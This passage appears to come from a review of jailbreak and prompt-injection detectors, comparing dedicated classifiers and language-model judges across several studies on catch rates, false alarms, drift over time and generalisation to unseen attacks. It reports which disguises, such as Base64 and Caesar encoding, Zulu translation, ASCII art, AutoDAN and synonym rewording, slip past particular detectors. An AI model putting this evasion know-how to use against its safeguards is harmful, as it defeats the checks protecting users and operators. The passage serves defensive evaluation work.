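| --- | --- | --- |
| Label the input safe or unsafe | 11.0% | 1.4% |
| The instruction names indirect injection | 23.5% | 0.5% |
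| The instruction includes three worked examples | 46.0% | 3.5% |
| The judge plays a security analyst | 93.0% | 18.9% |

Naming the attack in the question doubled the detection rate and reduced false alarms, so there is little reason to use a general safety question to detect injections.

The 93% under the security analyst instruction is much less impressive than it looks, because the judge flagged 91.1% of the harmless emails from BIPIA, one of the injection datasets. It was barely distinguishing attacks from ordinary mail. It also flagged 40.6% of the prompts in OpenOrca, a collection of ordinary instructions.

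All of these results come from one model with 8 billion parameters, and the generalist judge in the LLMail-Inject challenge did much better. Fomin's figures are good evidence that a generalist judge's result means little unless you know the instruction and the model, but they don't show that judges are bad at detecting injections.

Another drawback, according to Fomin, is that each instruction gives one fixed pair of error rates, with no threshold to adjust. This is true only if the operator uses the judge's answer alone. An operator with access to the probabilities of "safe" and "unsafe" can turn them into a score, as Shieldstral does.

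### Nineteen detectors on six datasets

Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026), in *BELLS-O*, compared 33 systems from 17 developers. None of the three works for a company that sells detectors. They ran 19 of the systems on jailbreaks and injections: 14 generalist judges and five dedicated detectors. The jailbreak test has 19,049 prompts from four datasets, and the injection test has 2,228 prompts from two. These are some of the results, averaged over the datasets and rounded:

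| Detector | Jailbreaks caught | False-positive rate | Injections caught | False-positive rate | Time per prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lakera Guard | 95% | 82% | 96% | 14% | 0.21 s |
| PIGuard | 73% | 59% | 92% | under 1% | 0.21 s |
| LLM Guard | 63% | 50% | 63% | under 1% | 0.02 s |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 52% | 31% | 58% | under 1% | 0.03 s |
| GPT-5.2 as judge | 91% | 16% | 66% | 2% | 1.25 s |
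| gpt-oss-120b as judge | 88% | 15% | 69% | 3% | 2.46 s |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 as judge | 78% | 14% | 46% | under 1% | 2.03 s |

The generalists had higher median detection rates on three of the four jailbreak datasets. The exception was In-the-Wild, a collection of jailbreaks that people have used in practice. Prompt Guard 2 caught 93.1% of those, compared with 84.2% for GPT-5.2, the best generalist. Waibl and colleagues had no verified harmless prompts to go with that dataset, so they give no false-positive rate for it.

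PIGuard and Lakera Guard beat every generalist at detecting injections. For many applications, I think it is roughly right to use a generalist judge for jailbreaks and a dedicated classifier for injections, but the two tests support this advice less well than the table suggests.

### What counted as a false alarm

Waibl and colleagues labelled a harmless request inside a jailbreak wrapper as harmless. A detector that responds to a jailbreak's form is designed to flag such input, like the earlier role-play story and bread question, so each of these flags counts as an error under their labels.

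On role-play and similar scenarios, PIGuard flagged 91.3% of prompts with a harmful request and 94.0% of those with a harmless one, so it was detecting the scenario rather than the harmful request. GPT-5.2 flagged 95.0% of the harmful requests and 19.0% of the harmless ones, which makes it the better choice for an operator who only wants to stop harmful answers.

People seldom put harmless questions, such as ones about bread, inside jailbreaks, so PIGuard would flag less than 59% of ordinary chat. Many of the harmless prompts are also alike, since all 836 in BET, one of the four jailbreak datasets, are versions of a single sentence. Without BET, Prompt Guard 2's average false-positive rate would be about 21% instead of 31%.

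Some of the jailbreaks avoid this problem because they have no suspicious wrapper. Two of the techniques place a harmful question among innocent questions and answers. Prompt Guard 2 and PIGuard each caught less than 7% of these jailbreaks, with false-positive rates of at most 5%. The median generalist caught about 90%, with a false-positive rate of 1% or less. This is much better evidence that the generalists recognise harmful requests that detectors of form miss.

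The generalists miss some attacks too. When the whole request was drawn in ASCII art, which forms large letters out of ordinary characters, their median detection rate was 10.1%. LLM Guard caught all of these prompts but also flagged every harmless one.

### Why the dedicated detectors led on injection

The injection test contains only 462 attacks, and the two datasets gave very different results:

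| Detector | Caught in Malignant (199 attacks) | False-positive rate | Caught in deepset (263 attacks) | False-positive rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PIGuard | 99.0% | 0.6% | 85.2% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 as judge | 96.0% | 1.2% | 36.5% | 3.5% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 93.5% | 0.2% | 22.8% | 0.3% |

PIGuard's lead over GPT-5.2 comes almost entirely from the collection that deepset published in 2023. Detectors released since then may have trained on it. Prompt Guard 2 is also a dedicated detector, but it did worse than GPT-5.2 on the same attacks.

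Waibl and colleagues also asked the judges whether each prompt was harmful, and an injection need not be. They acknowledge that asking about injection instead might narrow the gap, and Fomin's experiment with four instructions suggests that it could. The test therefore doesn't show that generalists are worse at detecting injections when asked to look for them.

It is even weaker evidence about email assistants, because Waibl and colleagues did not test agents or give the detectors a user's task to compare instructions with.

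### Delays, costs and missing answers

The median generalist took 37 times as long per prompt as the median dedicated detector. The times for detectors that ran locally leave out network delays, so the difference would be somewhat smaller if an operator called them over a network. Checking 1,000 prompts cost $1.05 with GPT-5.2, $0.14 with gpt-oss-120b and $0.07 with PIGuard.

Judges sometimes gave no verdict because they refused in writing, returned an error or produced something that the software couldn't read as a label. Waibl and colleagues left these cases out of the rates, but an operator has to either block such a prompt or let it through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no verdict on 843 of the 1,766 harmless prompts in the injection test. Blocking all 843 would raise its false-positive rate from the published 2% to nearly 50%, though some of the failures may have been temporary errors that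 a second attempt would fix.

### What a single detector would save

The most obvious benefit of using one detector for both jobs is avoiding a second call, but this matters only if both detectors are large. If a judge takes more than a second, adding a 0.03-second Prompt Guard scan barely changes the total delay, especially if the two run in parallel.

A better argument for a single detector is that the two attacks may share signals, so training on one could help with the other. Fomin has some evidence for this. He normally left only the test dataset out of training, but in another experiment he left out every dataset of the same type. The probe's accuracy fell slightly on indirect injections, from 62.3% to 61.6%, and on jailbreaks, from 70.8% to 69.8%, but it dropped from 71.1% to 44.6% on plain harmful requests.

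So the probe detected indirect injections about as well after training on other attacks as it did when its training data also included other indirect injections. This could mean that the attacks share signals, or that the injection datasets differ so much that training on one helps little with another. Fomin doesn't give false-positive rates for these probes, which makes the result harder to interpret.

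A single detector might also do better on attacks that combine both methods, such as a role-play story planted on a web page. If the story and the embedded instruction are each only slightly suspicious, two detectors could both let the page through, while one detector could add up the evidence. Neither study tested this. Fomin's "mixed" category consists of datasets that contain several types of attack, not attacks that combine them.

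### What two detectors would add

Fomin's figures allow a rough estimate of how a pair would perform. Suppose an operator runs Prompt Guard 2 and Llama Guard on every input and blocks whatever either one flags. If their misses are independent, the share of jailbreaks they catch is

$$1 - (1 - 0.485)(1 - 0.289) \approx 63\%.$$

The same calculation gives 54% for indirect injections, and the pair would catch at least 97.4% of plain harmful requests. Its false-positive rate would be at most 3.4%. Fomin's probe, with a false-positive rate of 3.0%, caught 56% of jailbreaks, 60% of indirect injections and 64% of plain harmful requests. The pair would be about as good as the single probe on jailbreaks and injections, and much better on plain harmful requests, even though neither of its detectors specialises in indirect injection.

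The two detectors' misses are probably not independent. Depending on how much they overlap, the pair could catch between 48.5% and 77.4% of the jailbreaks, and between 37.3% and 64.7% of the indirect injections.

False alarms from separate detectors add up, so an operator who can accept a total false-positive rate of only 1% has to run each detector at a stricter threshold, which can make it miss many more attacks. Fomin's probe caught 60.4% of indirect injections at a false-positive rate of 3.0%, but only 20.5% at 0.4%.

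Operators can avoid part of this problem by choosing which inputs each detector screens. PIGuard tends to flag role-play, which is a nuisance in a chatbot for writers but matters much less if PIGuard screens only retrieved emails. A separate judge can screen the user's messages for harmful requests. A web page that contains a jailbreak still needs both checks, or a check of the assistant's output.

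Separate detectors also make it easier to choose the right response. The application can refuse when a user sends a jailbreak, but when an email contains an injection, the user has done nothing wrong, and the application should ignore the email's instruction and carry on with the user's request. The application can't choose between these responses from a single "malicious" label alone, although it often can if it also knows where the text came from.

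One model with two outputs could in principle combine these advantages, since it would need only one call and could use a separate threshold for each attack. Meta dropped the separate labels from Prompt Guard, but that classifier had no information about the user's task, so its failure is weak evidence against a version that has this information. To compare the designs fairly, researchers would need to train three versions of the same model on the same data, one for both attacks and one for each attack alone, and measure them at equal false-positive rates. Neither Fomin nor Waibl and colleagues did this. Their studies compare products that differ in size, training data and purpose, so they are more useful for choosing among existing detectors than for deciding whether to build one detector or two.

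## Why do detectors tied to known templates miss new jailbreaks?

Fomin's comparison and BELLS-O each measured detectors once, on attacks that were already public. Neither can show how long a detector stays good after its developers finish training it. There is a simple argument that a detector tied to known templates will get worse:

1. The purpose of a jailbreak stays the same, but many different texts can serve it.
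2. Once a template becomes well known, developers train their models to refuse it, and users move on to other templates.
3. A detector trained on the old templates may have learned to recognise their wording.
4. The new templates have different wording, so the detector lets them through.

If each of 20 words in a story can be any of five synonyms, the story has about 95 trillion versions, even with the same plot. It is less certain that users switch templates because developers patch them. Piet and colleagues describe this process, and votes on JailbreakChat did move from one template to another during 2023, but the votes don't show why people switched.

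A detector can learn the wording of known templates because training only requires it to separate the examples it has. Suppose a phrase appears in 95% of the jailbreaks in the training data and 0.1% of the harmless prompts. A detector that relies on the phrase has a true-positive rate of 95% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, so more training can improve it only slightly. If only 20% of jailbreaks contain the phrase a year later, the detector catches only 20% of them, and its false-positive rate is still 0.1%.

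The operator may not notice this decline, because missed attacks trigger no alerts. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) proposes running a second detector alongside the usual one to signal when the mix of incoming attacks has changed enough to require recalibration.

Piet and colleagues assume that the mix of prompts changes over time but that the correct label for any given prompt does not. If so, a detector that had learned exactly what makes a prompt a jailbreak would never go out of date. Real detectors go out of date because they learn features that only correlated with jailbreaks in the training data. To generalise, a detector needs to rely on something an attacker can't remove without losing the jailbreak, such as the harmful request or the harmful response.

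### The comparison with antivirus software

Piet and colleagues compare jailbreak detectors to antivirus software. Traditional antivirus programs look for *signatures*, which are sequences of bytes from known malicious programs. A signature can be used to find copies of a program with very little computation, but it fails once the program's author changes those bytes, even if the program still does the same damage.

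Learned detectors go out of date too. *DRIFT* (2026) examines three classifiers that detect the internet domain names some malware generates automatically. All three missed many more of these names as time passed after training. Classifiers trained on 2023 data started with fairly low error rates but got worse rapidly within a year or two.

The comparison with malware is inexact because a malware author can change a program's bytes without changing its behaviour, while rewording a jailbreak may stop it from working.

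### Dating the jailbreaks of 2023

To test the argument on jailbreaks, researchers need to know when people used each one. Companies keep their users' prompts private, so Piet and colleagues built *JailbreaksOverTime* from public sources. It contains 19,650 harmless prompts and 3,900 jailbreaks, covering February to December 2023. The harmless prompts come from WildChat, a collection of dated chatbot conversations. About 900 of the jailbreaks come from dated posts on sites such as Reddit and Discord. The other 3,000 are the ones generated from JailbreakChat's templates, and their dates are reconstructed.

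The Internet Archive had saved 188 copies of JailbreakChat from those months, each showing every template's votes. Piet and colleagues used them to estimate each template's net votes (upvotes minus downvotes) on the days between copies. They treated the day a template's net votes peaked as the day it came into use, and ignored its earlier votes.

For each day, they then drew ten templates at random. Each draw had an equal chance of imitating a novice, who uses a popular template, or an experienced user, who uses one that is gaining votes. If $v_i$ is the number of net votes for template $i$, a novice picks it with probability

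$$\frac{\max(v_i, 0)}{\sum_j \max(v_j, 0)}.$$

An experienced user's choice depends on $dv_i/dt$, the rate at which template $i$ gains votes, instead of its net votes $v_i$. Suppose an older template has 900 net votes and gains one a day, while a newer one has 100 and gains nine a day. Novices pick the older template 90% of the time and experienced users pick it 10% of the time, so each template supplies about half of that day's jailbreaks.

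These dates are good enough to put the templates in a rough order, but they can make the drift look larger than it is. A template posted in March counts as new in September if its votes peaked then, although a defender could have collected it in March. However, all 3,000 prompts come from 74 templates (the draws never picked the other two), so later months contain many repeats of earlier templates, which are easier to detect. The repeats carry different harmful requests, so a detector can't succeed by memorising the requests.

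The dataset leaves out jailbreaks that unfold over several messages and jailbreaks written for a single request. These may change faster or slower than shared templates.

### A detector trained on one month

Piet and colleagues trained one version of their 3-billion-parameter classifier on the first month of data and left it unchanged for the other nine. Over that time, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%.

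In the last month, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the unchanged detector missed 5.5% of jailbreaks, while a regularly retrained version missed 0.3%. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the unchanged detector missed only 2.5%, so many of the jailbreaks it missed at the stricter threshold must still have received fairly high scores.

The last-month figures come from a single training run, so the exact numbers are uncertain. When Piet and colleagues repeated the training ten times, the unchanged detector's results for the whole period had a margin of error of about two percentage points. The last month's 5.2-point difference is well outside that margin.

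A miss rate of 5.5% could mean that the detector failed completely on a few templates or slightly on many. If a share $s$ of the last month's jailbreaks came from unfamiliar templates, and the detector missed a share $m$ of those and 0.2% of the rest, then

$$(1-s) \times 0.2\% + s\,m = 5.5\%.$$

Unfamiliar jailbreaks made up only about 5% of the total if the detector missed all of them, and about 54% if it missed one in ten. A single popular template could account for the 5%.

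Piet and colleagues also tried two attacks that don't appear in the dataset, AutoDAN and GCG, which both search for jailbreak text automatically. Even the regularly retrained detector caught only 10% of the AutoDAN prompts that drew a harmful response, and 14% of the GCG ones. If such attacks made up a tenth of all jailbreaks, that detector would miss about 9% of the total instead of 0.3%.

A model about a third of the size, trained on the same first month, caught 93.5% of jailbreaks over the whole period at a false-positive rate of 1%, compared with 98.0% for the larger model. When Piet and colleagues retrained the smaller model every week with correct labels, it caught 99.7%. It could therefore learn to recognise the new jailbreaks, but it was worse than the larger model at recognising them from old examples alone.

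The people who wrote and shared these templates were trying to get past the safety training of chatbots, not the detector, and Piet and colleagues assume that attackers don't know about the detector or don't adapt to it. The rise to 5.5% is a by-product of their search for jailbreaks that worked. An attacker who could see which prompts the detector blocked would probably cause a much faster rise.

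### What five products recognised in 2025

Another way to test whether a detector relies on wording is to keep the harmful request the same and change how it is presented. Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn did this in *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (2025), using the benchmark BELLS, a predecessor of BELLS-O. They tested five detectors on the market and several generalist judges in January and February 2025.

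They turned 330 plainly harmful requests into about 4,200 jailbreaks. Most used stories or role-play. Others re-encoded the request, for example by writing it backwards or in Base64, a standard way of representing data as letters, digits and a few symbols. For a small third group, a language model repeatedly rewrote each prompt to make it more effective.

Two column headings in the paper's main results appear to be the wrong way round. As printed, they give Prompt Guard a detection rate of 54.5% on direct requests and 4.9% on jailbreaks. But the paper also lists detection rates on direct requests by category of harm, and Prompt Guard's average across those categories is 4.5%. The averages for two other products, Lakera Guard (66.5%) and LangKit (23.4%), also match the column labelled as jailbreaks. So does the text, which describes detection rates close to zero on some harmful questions asked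 directly. With the headings swapped back, some of the results are:

| Detector | Jailbreaks caught | Direct harmful requests caught | False-positive rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLM Guard | 79.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| NeMo (GPT-3.5 with a detailed prompt) | 79.5% | 86.2% | 18.9% |
| Lakera Guard | 77.8% | 66.5% | 10.1% |
| LangKit | 54.9% | 23.6% | 6.3% |
| Prompt Guard | 54.5% | 4.9% | 0.6% |
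| GPT-4 as judge | 86.8% | 86.6% | 1.5% |
| Mistral Large as judge | 64.4% | 87.0% | 10.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 as judge | 60.5% | 76.4% | 0.7% |

Prompt Guard flagged about 5% of the harmful requests without a disguise and about 55% of the disguised versions, so it was mostly responding to the disguise, as Meta intended. Such a detector has nothing to recognise when the disguise is unfamiliar. Mariaccia and colleagues report that Prompt Guard and LLM Guard did well on some sophisticated jailbreaks but failed on basic re-encodings.

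LLM Guard's overall score of 79.9% fits that description. Re-encoded prompts count for 19% of the jailbreak detection rate in the study's weighting, so a detector that caught every jailbreak except the re-encoded ones would score about 81%.

Correcting the headings also weakens the paper's conclusion that generalist judges outperform specialised detectors. That is true of their combined score, but LLM Guard and Lakera Guard both caught more jailbreaks than DeepSeek V3 or Mistral Large did. GPT-4 did well on everything, but it also helped label the test prompts, which Mariaccia and colleagues acknowledge may have given it a slight advantage.

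The study scored prompts without checking whether they worked on a model, so some of the missed re-encodings may have been harmless. Its results apply only to the detector versions available in early 2025. Waibl and colleagues have since tested newer systems, including Prompt Guard 2, in BELLS-O.

### The same requests before and after disguise

A guard model that looks for harmful requests should cope better with new stories, because the request is still in the prompt. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *DecipherGuard* by applying ten known transformations to each of 1,879 unsafe prompts, producing 18,790 jailbreaks. Llama Guard 3 caught 81.64% of the original prompts and 57.48% of the transformed ones. For OpenAI's moderation service, which also looks for harmful content, the rate fell from 76.64% to 39.19%.

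Most of Llama Guard's decline came from transformations that made the request hard to read. It caught 2.55% of prompts encoded in Base64, 4.84% of those in a Caesar cipher, which shifts every letter along the alphabet, and 32.73% of those translated into Zulu. Each transformation produced the same number of prompts, so Llama Guard must have caught an average of about 76% of the rest, which used templates or code. That is only about five points below its rate on the original prompts, so encoding and translation account for roughly 20 of the 24 points it lost.

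Yang and colleagues also blame the lack of jailbreak templates in Llama Guard's training data, but this seems to have mattered much less. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) also reports a substantial drop in a smaller test, where Llama Guard blocked 72% of 100 plain unsafe prompts but did worse after three kinds of disguise, including Base64.

Yang and colleagues then built their own detector, DecipherGuard. It first tries to undo Base64, Caesar ciphers and Zulu translation, then passes the text to a version of Llama Guard fine-tuned on 940 of the jailbreaks. It caught 94.05% of the jailbreaks in the test set. But the test used the same ten transformations as the training, and the decoder handles exactly the three that obscure the text. This is good evidence that a detector can learn to recognise a known transformation from about a hundred examples. To measure generalisation, they would have needed to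 leave some transformations out of the training.

False alarms also seem to have increased. The paper combines the true-positive rate $t$ and the false-positive rate $f$ into a single score, $\sqrt{t(1-f)}$. Solving for $f$ from the published scores gives about 0.1% for the original Llama Guard and 1.1% for DecipherGuard, on 2,000 ordinary instructions. The increase may be because Yang and colleagues fine-tuned the model only on examples with the answer "unsafe".

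### Perfect scores on old templates

*GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that relies on past attacks. It compares each prompt with a store of about 2,400 prompts, mostly from public jailbreak collections. If none is close enough, it compares the prompt with summaries of the techniques in 30 research papers on jailbreaks. It also checks the model's response.

The table gives the share of each attack that each of three detectors caught. For Llama Guard 4 and GuardrailAgent, an attack counts as caught if the detector flagged either the prompt or the response.

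| Attack | Prompt Guard, version 1 | Llama Guard 4 | GuardrailAgent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIM, a role-play template | 100% | 49.0% | 100% |
| DevMode, another role-play template | 100% | 64.8% | 100% |
| Base64 | 0% | 100% | 98.1% |
| Base64 combined with other techniques | 0% | 96.7% | 99.4% |
| Jailbreaks from WildJailbreak, a public collection | 43.8% | 54.0% | 87.5% |
| PAIR, in which a language model refines each prompt | 34.4% | 66.9% | 75.6% |

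The PAIR results are for attacks on ChatGLM3-6B, one of three models that Chang and colleagues used as targets.

GuardrailAgent caught every prompt based on the two templates, but its store includes prompts from the collection that Chang and colleagues cite as the source of both templates. Its perfect scores show that it can recognise attacks it has already stored. Prompt Guard got the same perfect scores with a much smaller model, but caught none of the encoded prompts.

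Llama Guard 4 had nearly the opposite results. It caught all the Base64 prompts, whereas Llama Guard 3 missed almost all of them in Yang and colleagues' test. Llama Guard 4 may have learned to decode Base64, or it may flag any encoded text. The harmless prompts used to test Llama Guard 4 were ordinary instructions and role-play, so we can't tell which explanation is right.

In another experiment, Chang and colleagues started GuardrailAgent without any external examples and added only attacks that it had missed in the prompt but caught in the response. After a few examples, it detected nearly all prompts based on AIM and DevMode. It improved much less on PAIR because PAIR's prompts have less in common. Templates are easy to recognise because people reuse them, and an attacker who has a language model rewrite every prompt removes much of that repetition.

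GuardrailAgent also quickly learned to catch AutoDAN, and the first version of Prompt Guard caught every AutoDAN prompt in this test. Yet Piet and colleagues' detector had missed about 90% of the AutoDAN prompts in their own test. Chang and colleagues explain that their AutoDAN prompts looked different but all conveyed the same role-play instruction as DevMode. An attack's name is therefore a poor guide to how unfamiliar its text will be to a detector.

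### What known templates are still good for

A detector based on old templates can still be useful for months. Piet and colleagues' unchanged detector caught 94.5% of jailbreaks after nine months at a strict threshold. When they trained it on a single week of data, it caught 98.0% over the whole period at a false-positive rate of 1%, as many as when they trained it on a full month. Shared templates changed slowly in 2023, though the dataset may exaggerate this because half of the draws favoured templates with the most votes, and older templates had had more time to collect votes.

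Detectors that look for familiar attacks can also raise few false alarms. Prompt Guard flagged 0.6% of the 1,000 harmless prompts in Chang and colleagues' test, and LLM Guard flagged none of the harmless prompts in Mariaccia and colleagues' study. Phrase rules and small encoders need little enough compute to run on every prompt. GuardrailAgent needs more because it calls a language model several times, and it takes an average of 6.8 seconds to check one prompt.

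Precision depends on what the store contains. GuardrailAgent had a false-positive rate of 1.6%, and Chang and colleagues traced the errors to matches with old jailbreaks. In one case, a request for a one-day itinerary in Rome matched a stored prompt that asked for a travel itinerary with safety advice. The stored prompt doesn't look like a jailbreak. It came from the same research collection that Piet and colleagues had relabelled by hand because they found its labels inaccurate. An operator who fills a store automatically from public collections will import such mistakes.

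Rewording a jailbreak to avoid a match can also make it less effective. Chang and colleagues took 1,440 jailbreaks and had GPT-4o-mini replace words with synonyms until each prompt no longer matched the store, or until it had made 20 attempts. Of these, 232 got past the store, 48 got past all of GuardrailAgent's checks on the prompt, and 20 drew a harmful answer from the protected model. About 70 of the original jailbreaks had drawn a harmful answer, so the rewording weakened the jailbreaks more than it weakened the detector. But the procedure didn't check whether a reworded prompt still worked as a jailbreak, and an attacker who checked that too would do better.

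A high detection rate on old templates is less useful if the protected model already refuses them. Developers can train their models on public jailbreaks, so a well-defended model would often refuse the attacks that are easiest to match. Chang and colleagues deliberately chose models with weak safety training, where a detector can add more protection. The same is true of some current models, such as the two for which FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks. For models where the same search found none, a store of known templates would add much less, and the detector's value would depend mainly on how well it recognises unpublished attacks.

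## How well do learned detectors recognise attacks they were not trained on?

Researchers estimate how well a detector will recognise jailbreaks that don't exist yet by keeping some existing attacks out of its training data and measuring how many of those attacks it catches. The result depends heavily on what they keep out, which might be a few copies of a template, a whole technique, a kind of harmful request or an entire dataset.

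### Why a random split makes detectors look good

Researchers usually test a classifier by shuffling the labelled examples, training on most of them and testing on the rest. This measures performance on new examples of the same kind. Jailbreak collections contain many copies of the same templates. Suppose a template appears 40 times in a collection, and a random fifth of the prompts become the test set. The template is new to the detector only if all 40 copies are in the test set, and the probability of that is $0.2^{40}$, which is practically zero. Even with three copies, the probability is 0.8%.

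Removing the repeated templates wouldn't be enough, because prompts from one source also tend to share formatting, length and style. Fomin points out that a classifier could learn to label text formatted like WildJailbreak, a collection of jailbreaks, as malicious and text formatted like Enron's emails as harmless. It would do very well on a random split without learning much about attacks.

### Leaving out one dataset at a time

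A *leave-one-dataset-out test* keeps every prompt from one source out of the training data. Given datasets $D_1, \dots, D_K$, the researcher trains a detector $f$ on all of them except $D_i$, tests it on $D_i$, and repeats this for every $i$:

$$\text{LODO}_i = M\big(f_{\mathcal{D} \setminus D_i},\, D_i\big).$$

Here $\mathcal{D} \setminus D_i$ is the collection without $D_i$, and $M$ is a performance measure such as accuracy. The method comes from research on domain generalisation, which studies how classifiers perform on data from new sources.

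Fomin applied it to his collection of about 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets. Attacks make up 47% of the prompts. He merged one tiny dataset into another that used the same system prompt, leaving 17 to hold out in turn. He trained probes on the activations of four language models and compared the results with five-fold cross-validation, which splits the data at random into five parts and holds out each in turn.

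| Model whose activations the probe reads | AUC, random split | AUC, dataset left out | Published gap (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

(The last two AUCs actually differ by 16.9 points, which is more than rounding can explain.)

AUROC fell from 0.996 to 0.912. This means that, across all pairs of one attack and one harmless prompt, the share in which the detector rated the harmless prompt as more suspicious rose 22-fold, from 0.4% to 8.8%.

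Some of the fall may come from the way the AUC combines the datasets. A different probe scores each held-out dataset, so the pooled AUC compares attacks scored by one probe with harmless prompts scored by another. If one probe generally gives lower scores, many of these comparisons will be wrong even if it ranks the prompts in its own dataset well. The best threshold did vary between datasets, from 0.01 to 0.73. But the probes sometimes ranked prompts poorly within a single held-out dataset too. The AUC was 0.994 on the easiest mixed dataset and only 0.655 on BIPIA, which contains injections in emails, code and tables.

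Varying thresholds would also be a problem in practice, because an operator has to choose one before new attacks arrive. The threshold with the best overall F1 score on the held-out data was 0.01, compared with a default of 0.5, so many unfamiliar attacks received scores that a probe would normally give to harmless text.

### Which datasets were hardest

Six of the datasets come with official test sets, so Fomin could compare the probe's accuracy on new prompts from a familiar source with its accuracy when he left the source out:

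| Dataset | Familiar source | Source left out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| jayavibhav (jailbreaks, injections and harmless prompts) | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Mosscap (attempts to extract a password) | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Qualifire (jailbreaks, role-play and harmless prompts) | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron (harmless emails) | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| deepset (injections and harmless prompts) | 80.2% | 77.7% |
| SafeGuard (manipulative and harmless prompts) | 97.9% | 96.7% |

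The two columns use different prompts from each dataset, so small differences between them mean little. A small gap also doesn't always show that the probe generalises well. On the deepset collection, the gap is small because the probe did poorly even when it had trained on that source.

The Enron result shows how leaving out a dataset can make the test unrealistically hard. Leaving out Enron removes 10,000 harmless emails from the training data. The remaining datasets built around emails are LLMail-Inject, which is all attacks, and BIPIA, which is 95% attacks. Email was therefore strongly associated with attacks in the training data, and the probe flagged 17.4% of the Enron messages. An operator who screens email would surely include ordinary email in the training data.

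The test is also easier because some harmless prompts appear in more than one of the benchmark's datasets, so leaving one dataset out of training doesn't make all of its prompts new to the detector. Fomin found no such duplicates among the attacks.

Results also varied widely between datasets of the same type. With the source left out of training, the Llama probe was right on 78.6% of WildJailbreak but caught only 55.8% of a collection of multilingual jailbreaks. Among plain harmful requests, it caught 90.8% of AdvBench and 42.8% of HarmBench. A single figure for "unseen jailbreaks" therefore depends heavily on which jailbreaks the researcher chose.

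### From 98.9% to 0% on the same attacks

Results varied most on InjecAgent, the dataset of injections in tool results. When Fomin left this dataset out of training, the probe on Llama 3.1 8B caught 98.9% of its attacks, while the probe on Qwen 3.5 2B caught none.

One possible explanation is that neither probe was responding to the injected instructions. InjecAgent is the only dataset in the benchmark that contains tool calls, and all 1,054 of its prompts are attacks. Their format was not in either probe's training data, so a probe that responded mainly to format could easily flag nearly all of them or nearly none. Adding harmless tool results to the test would show whether the probes were responding to the format.

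Results were still inconsistent with the much larger Llama 3.3 70B. A probe caught 28.7% of the InjecAgent attacks when it used one layer and 64.8% when it used the last layer. A classifier that used a different representation of the earlier layer caught all of them.

The detection rate also depended on which token's activations the probe read. On LLMail-Inject, the Llama 3.1 probe caught 71.4% of attacks when it read the activations at the end of the user's message, but only 29.1% when it read them four tokens later, just before the model's reply. On HarmBench, it caught more attacks at the later position (65.0%) than at the earlier one (42.8%).

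An operator can't use such results to choose the best configuration for an attack that hasn't appeared yet. For models other than Llama 3.1, Fomin chose the layer and token position by overall accuracy on the held-out datasets, so even his lower AUCs are probably slightly optimistic.

### Recognising the dataset instead of the attack

Fomin suspected that the probes relied on *dataset shortcuts*, features that predict the label only because of which datasets are in the training data. Six of the benchmark's 17 datasets contain only attacks and five contain only harmless prompts, so a probe can label any prompt from these datasets correctly just by recognising its source.

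A classifier that recognised every dataset perfectly, had learned nothing else, and always guessed the dataset's more common label would be about 90% accurate on the whole benchmark. It would make no errors on the 11 datasets with a single label and about 10,600 on the other six. Fomin's Llama probe was 81.8% accurate when he left each dataset out of training in turn.

The datasets were easy to tell apart. A classifier trained on the same activations identified which dataset a prompt came from 89.1% of the time, and another version reached 96.6%. Random guessing among 18 datasets would be right about 5.6% of the time.

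Datasets with a single label can't fully explain the drop, though. Accuracy fell by an average of 12.5 points on five datasets with a reasonable mix of attacks and harmless prompts when Fomin left each one out of training.

### Measuring the shortcuts

Fomin looked for individual shortcuts with a sparse autoencoder, a network that converts a model's activations into a much longer list of features, nearly all of them zero for any given token. Ideally, each feature corresponds to a single concept, such as role-play or email formatting. He trained a classifier on these features and measured how much each feature's weight depended on any one dataset.

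Let $w_j$ be the weight of feature $j$ when the classifier trains on everything, and $w_j^{(-i)}$ its weight when dataset $i$ is left out. The feature's *retention* is

$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}.$$

If a feature has a weight of 2.0 in the full classifier and at least 1.8 whichever dataset is left out, its retention is 0.9. If leaving out one particular dataset reduces the weight to 0.1, its retention is 0.05, so nearly all of its apparent value came from that dataset. A negative retention means that the feature switched from being evidence of an attack to being evidence of harmless text, or the reverse.

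Fomin called a feature a shortcut if its retention was at most 0.5. By that standard, 14 of the 50 features with the largest weights were shortcuts on Llama 3.1, and 22 of 50 were on Gemma. The cut-off is somewhat arbitrary. On Llama, a cut-off of 0.3 would give 7 shortcuts among the 50, and 0.7 would give 28.

Eight of the 14 shortcuts on Llama were active about as often on harmless prompts as on attacks, so a developer might have suspected them anyway. The other six were at least 1.5 times as likely to be active on attacks, so they look like useful signals. One of these six lost 97% of its weight when Fomin left out the jayavibhav dataset.

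Low retention doesn't prove that a feature is useless. If two features carry similar information, leaving out a dataset may shift weight from one to the other, giving the first low retention even if it reliably indicates an attack. Taking the minimum over 18 datasets also means a single unusual dataset can give a feature a low score.

Removing the 14 shortcuts barely changed the average AUC on the mixed datasets, which went from 0.867 to 0.866. Fomin therefore doesn't claim that the shortcuts cause the gap, and suggests that other features made up for the missing ones. Some of those other features may be shortcuts too, since 43% of the top 200 features had low retention and Fomin removed only those in the top 50. Dataset shortcuts are still a plausible cause of the gap, but this experiment doesn't confirm that they are.

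### Seven fixes that didn't work

Fomin also tried seven standard methods for helping a classifier generalise to new sources. He tested the last one in the table on Gemma and the rest on Llama 3.1.

| Method | Change on held-out data (points) |
| --- | --- |
| Train against a second classifier that tries to identify the dataset | +0.4 |
| Remove the 16 directions in the activations that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
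| Give prompts from small datasets more weight | −1.0 |
| The same, with a milder adjustment | −0.5 |
| Give each type of attack equal weight | −0.8 |
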